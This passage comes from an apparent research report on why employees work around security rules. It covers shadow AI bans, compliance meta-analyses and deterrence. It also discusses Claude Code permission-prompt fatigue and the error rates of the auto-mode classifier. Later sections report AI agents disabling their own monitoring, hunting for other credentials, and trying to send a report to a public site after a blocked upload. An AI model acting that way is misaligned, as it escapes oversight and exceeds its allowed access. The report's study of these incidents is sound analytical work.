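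Several other interviewees feared that a ban would push people to use their own devices. One said that employees could photograph their screens. The employer would then lose its logs of what staff had uploaded, and so the chance to talk to the people involved. Whether a ban reduces the risk depends on how many people obey it, as with the two-minute timeout on the imaginary ward, and none of the interviewees could measure that.

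A ban on one AI tool should be easier to follow than a ban on all of them, because an employee who can use another tool loses little by complying. For example, all the Australian operators blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice.

Many of the operators introduced an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, and some blocked public tools only afterwards. Interviewees thought this reduced shadow AI but did not end it, particularly if the approved tool lacked something staff needed. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

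In the education study, 33 of the 107 educators whose institutions had warned them about the risks of shadow IT said they had changed their behaviour. Some dropped an app or chose a safer one, while others kept the app but gave it less data or turned on two-factor authentication. Some of the other 74 may have had nothing to change. The educators were responding to a warning, which is much milder than a ban.

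Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibiting unapproved AI barely changes the risk. That result depends on the model's assumption about how many employees obey, which an employer would need to find out. None of these studies measured use in the same workplace before and after a ban or the introduction of an approved tool. An employer could do this by introducing an approved tool in some departments a few months before others and comparing them. It would need anonymous surveys as well as network logs, because logged use would fall even if everyone had just switched to their phones.

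## What predicts who circumvents security rules

Banning an AI tool only works on employees who are willing to obey the ban. Researchers have tried to find out what distinguishes people who follow security rules from people who don't, mostly by asking employees in surveys how likely they are to comply and checking which of their other answers correlate with that likelihood.

### What the meta-analyses found

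A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, in *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017), combined 25 studies of compliance with security policies and sorted 105 possible influences into 17 categories. These are 11 of them:

| Predictor | Effect size | Share of people in the top half for the predictor who are also in the more compliant half |
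|---|---|---|
| Attitude to complying | 0.57 | 69% |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 | 68% |
| What other people at work expect | 0.54 | 68% |
| Top management's commitment | 0.47 | 66% |
| Chance of detection | 0.41 | 63% |
| Confidence in one's ability to comply | 0.38 | 63% |
| Seriousness of the threat | 0.34 | 61% |
| Cost of complying | −0.33 | 39% |
| Vulnerability to the threat | 0.18 | 56% |
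| Severity of punishment | 0.11 | 54% |
| Rewards | 0.05 | 52% |

The effect sizes are roughly correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no connection. The last column is calculated from the effect size, assuming both measures have a bell-shaped distribution. For example, an employer who knew only how burdensome each employee found the rules could guess whether that person was in the more or less compliant half of the workforce and be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in perceived burden are associated with about 11% of the variation in compliance.

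None of these predictors is strong enough to pick out individuals. Results also vary a lot between studies, and in 14 of the 17 categories they differed by more than chance differences between samples would explain. *Variables influencing information security*, a summary of another review, reports that 29 studies had tested over 60 variables and none stood out.

Attitude ranks as the top predictor partly because of how the studies measured compliance. Most asked people whether they intended to comply, and someone who says complying is worthwhile will probably also say they plan to do it. The two answers are nearly the same, so the correlation explains little about why people break rules.

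The order also changes when the studies ask about a specific rule, such as scanning for viruses or making backups, instead of the employer's security policy in general:

| Predictor | General policy | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| What other people at work expect | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Chance of detection | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Seriousness of the threat | 0.36 | 0.31 |
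| Cost of complying | −0.32 | −0.37 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The second column is more relevant here because a workaround always avoids a specific control, and in that column the burden of complying has the strongest relationship with compliance. However, the comparison is between different studies of different rules, so the studies of specific rules may also differ in other ways.

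In 2019, the same researchers published a larger meta-analysis of 95 papers, *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*. It put the effects of both detection and punishment severity between 0.30 and 0.50, which makes severity look considerably more important than it did in 2017.

The newest and largest meta-analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security Policy Compliance* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, combined 183 studies. It compared formal controls with informal ones, meaning pressure from a person's group and the person's own standards. Informal controls were generally more effective, and their effect was much the same across settings and research methods. The effect of formal controls depended on the national culture, how specific the policy was, and how the researchers measured behaviour.

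### Obstructive rules and stressful days

Respondents estimate the burden of complying themselves, and people with different jobs can see the same rule very differently. Balozian and Leidner, in *The Assumptions and Profiles Behind IT Security Behavior* (2017), interviewed 30 people at an American university with strict security. Ten of them thought that a breach was unlikely to do the university serious harm and that following the rules was not always important. Six of the ten worked in IT. Their job was to find software for other departments, and the university judged them on how many solutions they found and how quickly, but the security team turned down many of their proposals. They understood the technology well, so their view of the rules probably had more to do with what their job rewarded than with a lack of knowledge.

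D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about stress caused by burdensome, complex or ambiguous security requirements. They concluded that stressed employees cope by persuading themselves that breaking a rule isn't really wrong, known as moral disengagement, and that this makes them more likely to break it. But a single survey can't establish whether the stress came before the rule-breaking. Someone who has already broken a rule may find it comforting to describe the rule as unreasonable.

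Posey and Shoss followed the same remote workers from day to day in a two-week diary study. The workers were substantially more likely to break security rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed. Common sources of stress were family demands, fears about job security, and the security rules themselves. Employees worried that the rules would slow them down, take extra effort, change how they did their jobs, or make them feel constantly watched. About 18% of violations were meant to help a colleague.

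A later analysis of diaries from 333 of these workers compared each person with their own usual level. This removes lasting differences between people, such as some being both more anxious and more careless than others, which could link stress to violations even if stress had no effect. People committed more violations after security conflicted with their work more than usual. A second statistical model gave the same result.

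Other kinds of pressure had less consistent effects. In the main analysis, people broke more rules when family life interfered with work, but in the second model they broke fewer. Work interfering with family life had no significant effect. So the diaries are better evidence that obstructive rules lead to violations than that stress in general does. This fits the compliance budget, but it would also fit people simply weighing the pros and cons of following a rule.

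The diaries still depend on what people chose to report, and the participants were working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who had just broken a rule might also have been more likely to notice how much it got in the way.

### What colleagues and managers do

Employees who believe that people at work expect them to follow security rules are more likely to say they will. This could be because colleagues influence them. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so a person who shares passwords may overestimate how many colleagues approve of it. When a survey asks the same employees about their own intentions and other people's expectations, researchers can't tell from the answers how much of the correlation comes from each effect.

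The interviews described earlier are better evidence that colleagues actually influence one another. At the energy company and in hospitals, newcomers learned workarounds from their colleagues, so the group's habit existed before the newcomers had an opinion about it.

Disapproval from colleagues may also deter people more than punishment from their employer does. Guo and Yuan (2012), whose results appear in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, gave employees hypothetical situations and compared how much their own conscience, their workgroup's reaction and the organisation's penalties would deter them from breaking a rule. Conscience and the workgroup's reaction had significant effects. Once the researchers accounted for these, the organisation's penalties no longer did.

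The penalties may still be useful. Liu and colleagues found that formal controls also work indirectly, by shaping what employees think their group expects and what they expect of themselves. A reprimand may affect the person who receives it less than it affects colleagues who learn from it that the company takes the rule seriously.

There is less evidence about managers. The 2017 figure of 0.47 for top management's commitment comes from only three results, and it reflects executives' support for security rather than what line managers tell their teams to do. Several line managers in the interviews told their teams to share a login, but few surveys have measured how much difference such managers make.

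### Justifications

Neutralisation theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people who accept a rule can still break it without feeling guilty if they have a justification. Siponen and Vance (2010) applied the theory to security rules in *Neutralization*. They first asked Finnish security specialists which violations were common and important. The most frequent answer among the 54 who replied was failing to lock or log out of a computer.

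The researchers then wrote three short stories about employees. Pekka copies a customer database to an unencrypted memory stick so that he can work on a trip. Seija leaves her account logged in for others to use, as her manager has told her to. Hannu is travelling and gives a colleague his password because the colleague needs a file. Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same, and rated how far they agreed with various justifications. The correlations with their intention to break the rule were:

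| Measure | Example or meaning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | It is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | There was a deadline or little other choice | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My good work makes up for it | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | No harm is done | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The rule is unreasonable or takes too long | 0.45 |
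| Denial of responsibility | I wasn't sure what the policy was | 0.34 |
| Informal sanctions | Losing colleagues' or managers' respect | −0.30 |
| Formal sanctions | Official punishment | −0.28 |
| Shame | Being ashamed if others knew | −0.26 |

When the researchers analysed justifications and sanctions together, neither formal nor informal sanctions had a significant effect. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let x be formal sanctions, y the intention to break the rule, and z the appeal to higher loyalties. The correlation between x and z was −0.34. The correlation between x and y among people who agree equally with z is

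(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

= (−0.28 + 0.34 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.34²)(1 − 0.66²)) ≈ −0.08.

Allowing for just one justification therefore reduces the correlation for formal sanctions from −0.28 to −0.08.

Punishment may not deter people who have a good enough justification. Alternatively, people who expect punishment may find the justification less convincing. Punishment would then have an indirect effect, which holding justification constant would hide. The survey fits both interpretations. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security*, which surveyed 246 UK employees, gives the first some support, since it found that sanctions had less effect on the intentions of people who accepted more justifications.

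The high correlations for justifications are also less impressive than they look. Hannu breaks a rule to help get work done, and the question with the strongest result asks whether it is all right to break a rule to get a job done, so anyone who would copy Hannu is almost bound to agree. Some of the other questions measure things that other studies treat as separate predictors. Agreeing that it is less wrong to break a rule that takes too much time partly reflects burden, and agreeing that a tight deadline makes it all right partly reflects time pressure.

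An excuse for breaking a security rule can be true. A student doctor without an account has little choice but to break the rule, and calling this explanation a neutralisation makes it sound like a way to ease guilt. Justifications are probably best seen as one way a burdensome rule leads to violations, which is also how D'Arcy and colleagues describe stress.

### Whether certainty matters more than severity

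Information systems researchers borrowed deterrence theory from criminology in the 1980s (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2021, *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*). According to the theory, people are less likely to break a rule if they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick.

In the earlier inequality, the expected penalty was pF, the chance of being caught times the penalty, so doubling p has the same effect as doubling F. But an employer usually has much more room to raise p. If the chance of being caught is 1%, an employer might be able to raise it to 50%, while few penalties are worse than dismissal. A low chance of being caught could also explain why the severity of the penalty often seems not to matter.

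In surveys, the certainty of punishment tends to predict compliance better than its severity, but not consistently. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 studies published between 2000 and 2022, some of them about personal internet use rather than security. Foth (2016), who studied data protection in hospitals, and Kuo and colleagues (2017), who surveyed nurses about the privacy of patient records, both found an effect for certainty but not for severity. But D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) found that people who expected severe punishment were less inclined to misuse systems. Two surveys by Herath and Rao (2009) linked severe punishment to lower intentions to comply.

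Part of the disagreement may come from differences between employees. Li and colleagues (2010) found that severe penalties deterred only people with very weak personal objections to misusing the internet at work. Among people with moderate or strong objections, severe penalties were associated with weaker intentions to comply. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) similarly found that employees who liked a security policy followed their own standards whatever the punishment, while those who disliked it but complied anyway responded mainly to how severe the punishment was. Most people who use workarounds accept that security matters, so they may be among the employees least affected by harsher penalties.

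The effect of sanctions also depends on the type of violation. Li and colleagues (2021) found that sanctions made a negligible difference to personal internet use at work, probably because hardly anyone expects serious punishment for something so common. Silic and colleagues (2017) found that none of formal punishment, other people's disapproval or shame deterred people from intending to use shadow IT. The same may be true of bans on AI tools, although one survey of intentions isn't enough to tell.

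Trang and Brendel (2019), in a meta-analysis of deterrence studies, also concluded that sanctions have an overall effect but that it depends on the context. Claims that punishment works should therefore specify for whom and for which violations. Where a rule is a mild nuisance and breaking it is easy to detect, a credible chance of being caught may be enough to deter people. But increasing the penalty doesn't provide a nurse with a working scanner, and if the rule stops her from treating a patient, the harm from complying is so great that almost no realistic penalty would outweigh it.

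Deterrence can also add to the burden. The diary study provided weaker evidence that people broke more rules when they were more worried than usual about monitoring and privacy. Posey and colleagues (2011) linked monitoring to more computer abuse. Installing monitoring software may raise both the chance of detection and employees' resentment.

### Perceived risk and knowledge of the rule

People who think a threat is serious are somewhat more likely to comply (0.34 in the 2017 meta-analysis), but feeling vulnerable to it makes less difference (0.18). Balozian and Leidner offer a possible reason why people who fear a breach aren't always careful. Four of their interviewees believed that a breach could damage the university, but thought that someone getting into their own computer or account would not count as a breach. A person who believes this might take cyberattacks seriously and still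 share a password.

Washington State University's *Carrot or Stick?* describes a study of remote workers in which fear of what could go wrong was the greatest motivator. Fear worked best when people also understood how severe the threats were and knew what to do about them.

Whether employees know a rule is not very useful for predicting workarounds, because ignorance can explain accidental violations but not deliberate attempts to get around the rule. Knowing the reasons for a rule might still affect whether they think it is worth following.

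Studies suggest that security training changes what people know more easily than what they do. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of such training. For knowledge, attitudes and similar measures, the effect was 1.02 standard deviations, so the average trained person scored higher than about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations, so the average trained person scored higher than about 64%. The 95% confidence interval for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, which is compatible with anything from slight harm to a large benefit. The researchers' conclusion that training shows a clear inability to change behaviour is therefore too strong.

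Many people nevertheless seem to think that violations come from ignorance or bad character. Ophoff and Renaud, in *Revealing the Cyber Security Non-Compliance "Attribution Gulf"* (2021), had 40 people rank 26 explanations drawn from research. The largest group with a shared view (nine people) ranked dishonesty and habit highest and rejected the idea that rules were too difficult to follow. A group of six blamed habit and lack of knowledge, and strongly disagreed that security gets in the way of work. Only three were in the group that thought people know enough, comply up to a point and then look for workarounds. One of them emailed work to a personal address to avoid the restrictions on working from home. The sample was small, and the method was not designed to measure how common each view is. Still, managers who blame ignorance will naturally spend their money on training.

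### From intentions to behaviour

Of the 53 deterrence studies, 49 relied entirely on self-reports, and many measured only intentions. Even terms like "field study" can be misleading. Vance (2010), in *Why do employees violate IS security policies?*, reports three field studies with 1,423 respondents from seven organisations, an unusually large and varied group, but these were surveys about intentions to break rules. Chen, Ramamurthy and Wen (2012), in *Organizations' Information Security Policy Compliance*, call their study a field experiment because real employees took part in their normal surroundings, but it tested how those employees responded to imagined scenarios.

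Scenarios are useful because people find it easier to admit that they would do as Hannu did than that they shared a password last week. But scenarios also give respondents reasons that employees may not think about in real situations. In Hannu's scenario, sharing the password is expected to save the company a lot of time, and in Pekka's, someone was recently reprimanded.

Intentions predict behaviour only moderately well. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between the two across many kinds of behaviour, and notes that the evidence for changing behaviour by changing intentions is less convincing. Suppose the burden of complying has a correlation of −0.33 with intention and affects behaviour only through intention. Its correlation with behaviour would then be −0.33 × 0.53, or about −0.17, and it would account for only about 3% of the variation in behaviour.

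Questionnaires about intentions probably underestimate the effect of burden, because they miss obstacles that arise after a person has formed an intention. A nurse may start her shift intending to scan every medicine and then find that a wristband won't scan. This is less of a problem for measuring the effects of attitudes and ethics, which mostly influence what a person intends in the first place.

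Another problem is that most surveys measure the predictor and the outcome in the same questionnaire. People like to appear consistent, and somebody annoyed with the IT department may give negative answers throughout. Either tendency would strengthen the correlations. The surveys also measure only perceived burden, which the NIST diaries suggest can differ from actual burden.

Studies that use computer records avoid some of these problems, but the few in the deterrence literature concern cyberloafing, which is using the internet at work for personal reasons. Researchers estimate that it takes up one to two hours per employee per day, according to Culverhouse College of Business' *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024).

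Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees after their employer began monitoring internet use. Monitoring reduced cyberloafing only temporarily, so a survey taken soon after the change would have made it look successful. Monitoring also made employees less willing to help the organisation beyond what their jobs required, and this effect persisted.

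In the records Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) studied, punishing employees who broke the internet policy changed both their behaviour and their colleagues', and the effect lasted for the remaining three months of data. The study had no comparison group, so other events at the time could have contributed. Glassman and colleagues (2015) examined a filtering system that could block websites, set a quota or ask for confirmation, and found that asking for confirmation reduced cyberloafing most. A reminder may well be enough for somebody browsing idly, but an employee who needs a file before a deadline is likely to click "confirm" and carry on.

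These studies are useful mainly for showing that effects can fade and have side effects. They are less informative about workarounds, because people who browse the news at work are avoiding their primary task, while people who borrow a login are usually trying to finish it. Researchers would also need to check records of workarounds against direct observation, since some workarounds look like compliance in a log.

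Ranked by the strength of the evidence and not by the size of the correlation, the predictors come out in this order:

1. **Obstruction of work.** The survey correlations are only moderate, but they hold up for specific rules, and the diaries, interviews and hospital observations point the same way.
2. **Colleagues' and managers' behaviour.** The correlations for group expectations are large but shrink for specific rules. Interviews support them, but researchers have rarely measured what colleagues actually do.
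3. **Expected punishment.** Being caught has a moderate effect in surveys and some support from computer records, though it can fade. The evidence on severity is contradictory.
4. **Stress and time pressure.** The diaries link violations to stressful days, but it is hard to separate this from the effect of obstructive rules.
5. **Justifications.** They have some of the highest correlations, but the questions overlap heavily with the behaviour they are meant to predict.
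6. **Perceived risk.** Its effect is modest and depends on whether people connect the danger with their own actions.
7. **Knowledge of the rule.** It matters for accidental violations, but there is little evidence that it stops people who already know they are breaking a rule.

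## Working around AI safety restrictions

Most of the surveys asked people what they would do about a rule, whereas permission prompts record what people actually do. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an AI agent's action before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, showed these prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic then began moving many customers to "auto mode", in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Two Anthropic reports explaining auto mode contain unusually detailed figures on how people respond to a safety control that keeps interrupting them.

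### Clicking through prompts and switching them off

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, although the two reports may not have counted the same users or kinds of prompt. If the fall is real, users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands they disliked.

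Anthropic argues that the 97% approval rate suggests many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would also approve 97%. But users approve about 32 prompts for each one they reject, and it is easy to stop paying attention to a control that so rarely changes the outcome. Nurses in the American hospitals similarly overrode their barcode scanners about 19 times for every warning that led to a change.

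Users are more critical of plans than of commands. When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to read than a command, and users see it before they are absorbed in something else. However, a user may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the 39% shows that people read plans but doesn't show that they would spot a danger in one.

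According to Anthropic, the prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 17 minutes. The NIST employees minded the interruptions more than the lost time. An agent also has to wait for each answer, so a developer who goes to lunch may come back to find that it stopped at its first command.

Many developers have therefore told Claude Code to ask less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are almost as broad, such as allowing any program written in Python. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule, so the share of active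 users who let the agent run all or nearly all commands without approval is either 48% or about 24%.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The second figure is a share of sessions, not users, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

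A developer who approves prompts out of habit, without reading them, has technically complied and may not realise that they have stopped reading. The record doesn't show that the command went unread. A developer who switches the prompts off has decided that they aren't worth the trouble, and the settings file shows the change. The earlier inequality describes only this second developer's behaviour, because the first hasn't weighed the burden of complying against anything.

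People who tire of an AI tool's prompts may start to bypass its checks entirely. Anthropic says the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to do so. The account is a customer story in a product announcement, but it is what research on security fatigue would predict.

Bypassing the prompts is a workaround only if somebody requires them. Anthropic provides the setting for bypassing them, although the command that turns it on has "dangerously" in its name. A freelance programmer who uses it on a personal project doesn't break a rule, but an employee whose company requires the prompts does. Anthropic's figures don't separate these people, so they show what users do about a burdensome control when many of them are free to drop it, but not how many users break a rule.

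### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic also tested whether people notice when a prompt matters. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

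The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which it is possible to work out the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, so having a person review everything auto mode allowed would have added very little under these conditions. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, since the testers stopped only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

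The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is some of the most direct evidence that repetition weakens a security control, because it measures behavior rather than self-reported fatigue. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the drop.

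Fatigue also accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have read them, and others may have read them without seeing the danger. Shorter sessions would not have helped either group much.

The setting may have encouraged approval. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, which wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. A developer whose agent is about to change a database of real customers might look much more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The experiment is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands.

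Anthropic tried to fill this gap with real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from customers who had agreed to the use of their data, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

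These sessions had real consequences, but developers chose which mode to use, and those who chose auto mode may have used it for safer work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the mode were no safer.

### What the automated check gets wrong

Auto mode does not examine everything. Reading a file or editing one inside the project goes ahead automatically, since these actions are harmless or easy to undo. For most other actions, a classifier, here an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, makes a quick decision and blocks anything doubtful. It then takes a slower second look at whatever it has blocked. In March, Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second look:

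| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the quick decision alone would wrongly block about 17, while the full system would block about one. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid bothering people. The rest of the research suggests that this was sensible, because users who faced 17 pointless blocks might well have gone back to switching off the safety checks entirely.

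The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

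This can't be compared directly with the 11% of commands that auto mode missed in the August experiment. Those commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real actions came from an agent that was trying to help and went too far, which makes them harder to judge.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every command. In August, it said auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. Both claims can be true because the August comparison was with typical reviewers, most of whom are evidently not careful. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

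Anthropic benefits if customers believe these results. Agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer, and Anthropic reports in its announcement that companies' auto mode users produce about 25% more code changes and that a competitor's product did worse in a test. However, Anthropic also published some unflattering figures, and it described the 17% as "the honest number". It let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in Britain, attack the classifier with invented cases. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The experiment with the testers most needs to be repeated independently, preferably with developers working on their own projects.

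### When a safeguard is missing inside an AI company

Most Claude Code users are customers, but AI companies also have safety rules and technical limits on how their own staff may test, use, monitor or release models. If a model runs without a safeguard, the company may have decided not to apply it, an employee may have evaded it, or an AI agent may have disabled it. Only an employee's evasion is a workaround in the sense used for nurses and office workers.

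In the best-known incidents of 2026, the companies themselves had decided to test models without some safeguards, so staff who ran the tests as planned were not working around a rule. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models that hacked three companies in Anthropic's own tests also lacked the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public models. These decisions may have been unwise, but a capability test would presumably understate the danger if safeguards kept stopping the model.

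Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the lack of safeguards inside AI companies was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name any. A researcher looking for workarounds could easily mistake such cases for staff misconduct, because in both a safeguard is missing and the public learns of it only when something goes wrong.

In other cases, the agent acted without any such decision. OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That October, TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reported that the company had found a gap left by a monitoring exemption for weaker models.

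Some of Anthropic's incidents resemble office workarounds. An agent that could not log in began searching for other credentials. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. An employee who did the same would be borrowing a login or using shadow IT. The behaviour is similar, but researchers' explanations for employees' workarounds, such as fatigue or embarrassment, don't automatically apply to software.

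### Reported cases involving staff

There are very few confirmed cases of staff evading a safety restriction that applied to them. One of the clearest involves GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Microsoft says it and OpenAI set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release or further deployment. According to Windows Central, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the board's approval.

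When a team runs a test without going through an existing review step, it is a workaround only if the people responsible knew that the test needed approval. They might have thought that a test did not count as a release, in which case the problem was an unclear rule. The approval is missing either way, so a company can't tell which happened by checking for it.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's board of directors about the test in India. It also says that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

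In May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Sam Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

Murati now runs another AI company, and the testimony gives one side of a dispute. It also concerns what a chief executive told a colleague, which differs from an employee struggling with a rule that obstructs their work. If the account is right, a manager who believed the statement could have skipped the review in good faith. Staff at the energy company, too, sometimes broke the official policy while following what their managers told them.

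Leaders may also influence what others consider normal. Natasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour by Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is second-hand and does not establish that anyone skipped a safety review by following his alleged example.

In the other much-reported case, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter.

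The group got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said there was no sign that the activity had gone beyond the supplier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity.

The contractor used inside access to evade a restriction, apparently without wanting to do damage. But nothing suggests that the restriction was stopping the contractor from doing a job. The group seems to have wanted to use the model. The case is more like that of the Dutch hospital employees who opened a well-known patient's file than that of a nurse who borrows a login to give a medicine. An easier approval process would probably not have prevented it.

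The evidence consists of one reported case that may be a workaround, one that probably isn't, and some contested accounts of senior managers. This is far too little to estimate how often AI company staff get round safety restrictions, or whether they do so more than other employees. No published survey, diary study or observational study seems to have examined this. Workarounds could be more common than the few reported cases suggest, since hospital workarounds also went mostly unreported until researchers watched people at work. AI companies are secretive about their internal systems, so an employee who described a workaround might be revealing confidential information as well as admitting to breaking a rule.

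### The cost of strict security to AI research

There is little evidence about behaviour, but published security proposals give some idea of how burdensome strict restrictions would be. AI companies have good reason to protect their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's safeguards. The research organisation RAND has described five levels of protection. The highest is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, and some of the hardware it would need did not exist when RAND published its proposals.

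The argument that such security would slow research starts with researchers' need for access to models. Much AI safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available, for example to see how it responds to a new training method or whether monitoring catches its mistakes. Each additional person with access adds an account that an attacker could use. A company can reduce this risk by giving fewer people access, but researchers without access can't run these experiments. A hospital could, at least in principle, make logins so quick that security hardly interferes with treatment. Quicker logins would do less to resolve the conflict in AI safety research, because access itself creates much of the risk.

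Researchers would also lose time waiting. They might need approval for each experiment and each new piece of software, or have to wait for somebody to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. If an experiment takes a day and approval takes another, a researcher who does one experiment at a time gets through half as many in a year. Someone who can run several at once would lose less time, but the results of one experiment often determine the next.

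A company might also stop researchers from exporting large amounts of data, in case the data revealed something about the weights. This would especially affect people who study what happens inside a model, since they need a lot of this data. Researchers would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would hear less about other teams' findings. If the company did not trust its newest model, researchers might have to work without its help, which becomes a bigger loss as AI does more of the research.

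Some of these restrictions would add little security. A company could ban outside software, which might contain hidden malicious code, and write its own replacements. But flaws in a new internal tool may go unnoticed because it has few users, whereas popular outside tools have many users who report flaws. Hiring more engineers to write the replacements would also increase the number of insiders who could do damage.

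People who make this argument do not necessarily oppose strict security, and some think protecting technology that could cause extreme harm is well worth slowing research. But they warn against assuming that staff will adapt immediately. If a company introduced the strictest rules all at once, its security team would probably get a great many requests for exceptions from people who said they could no longer do anything useful.

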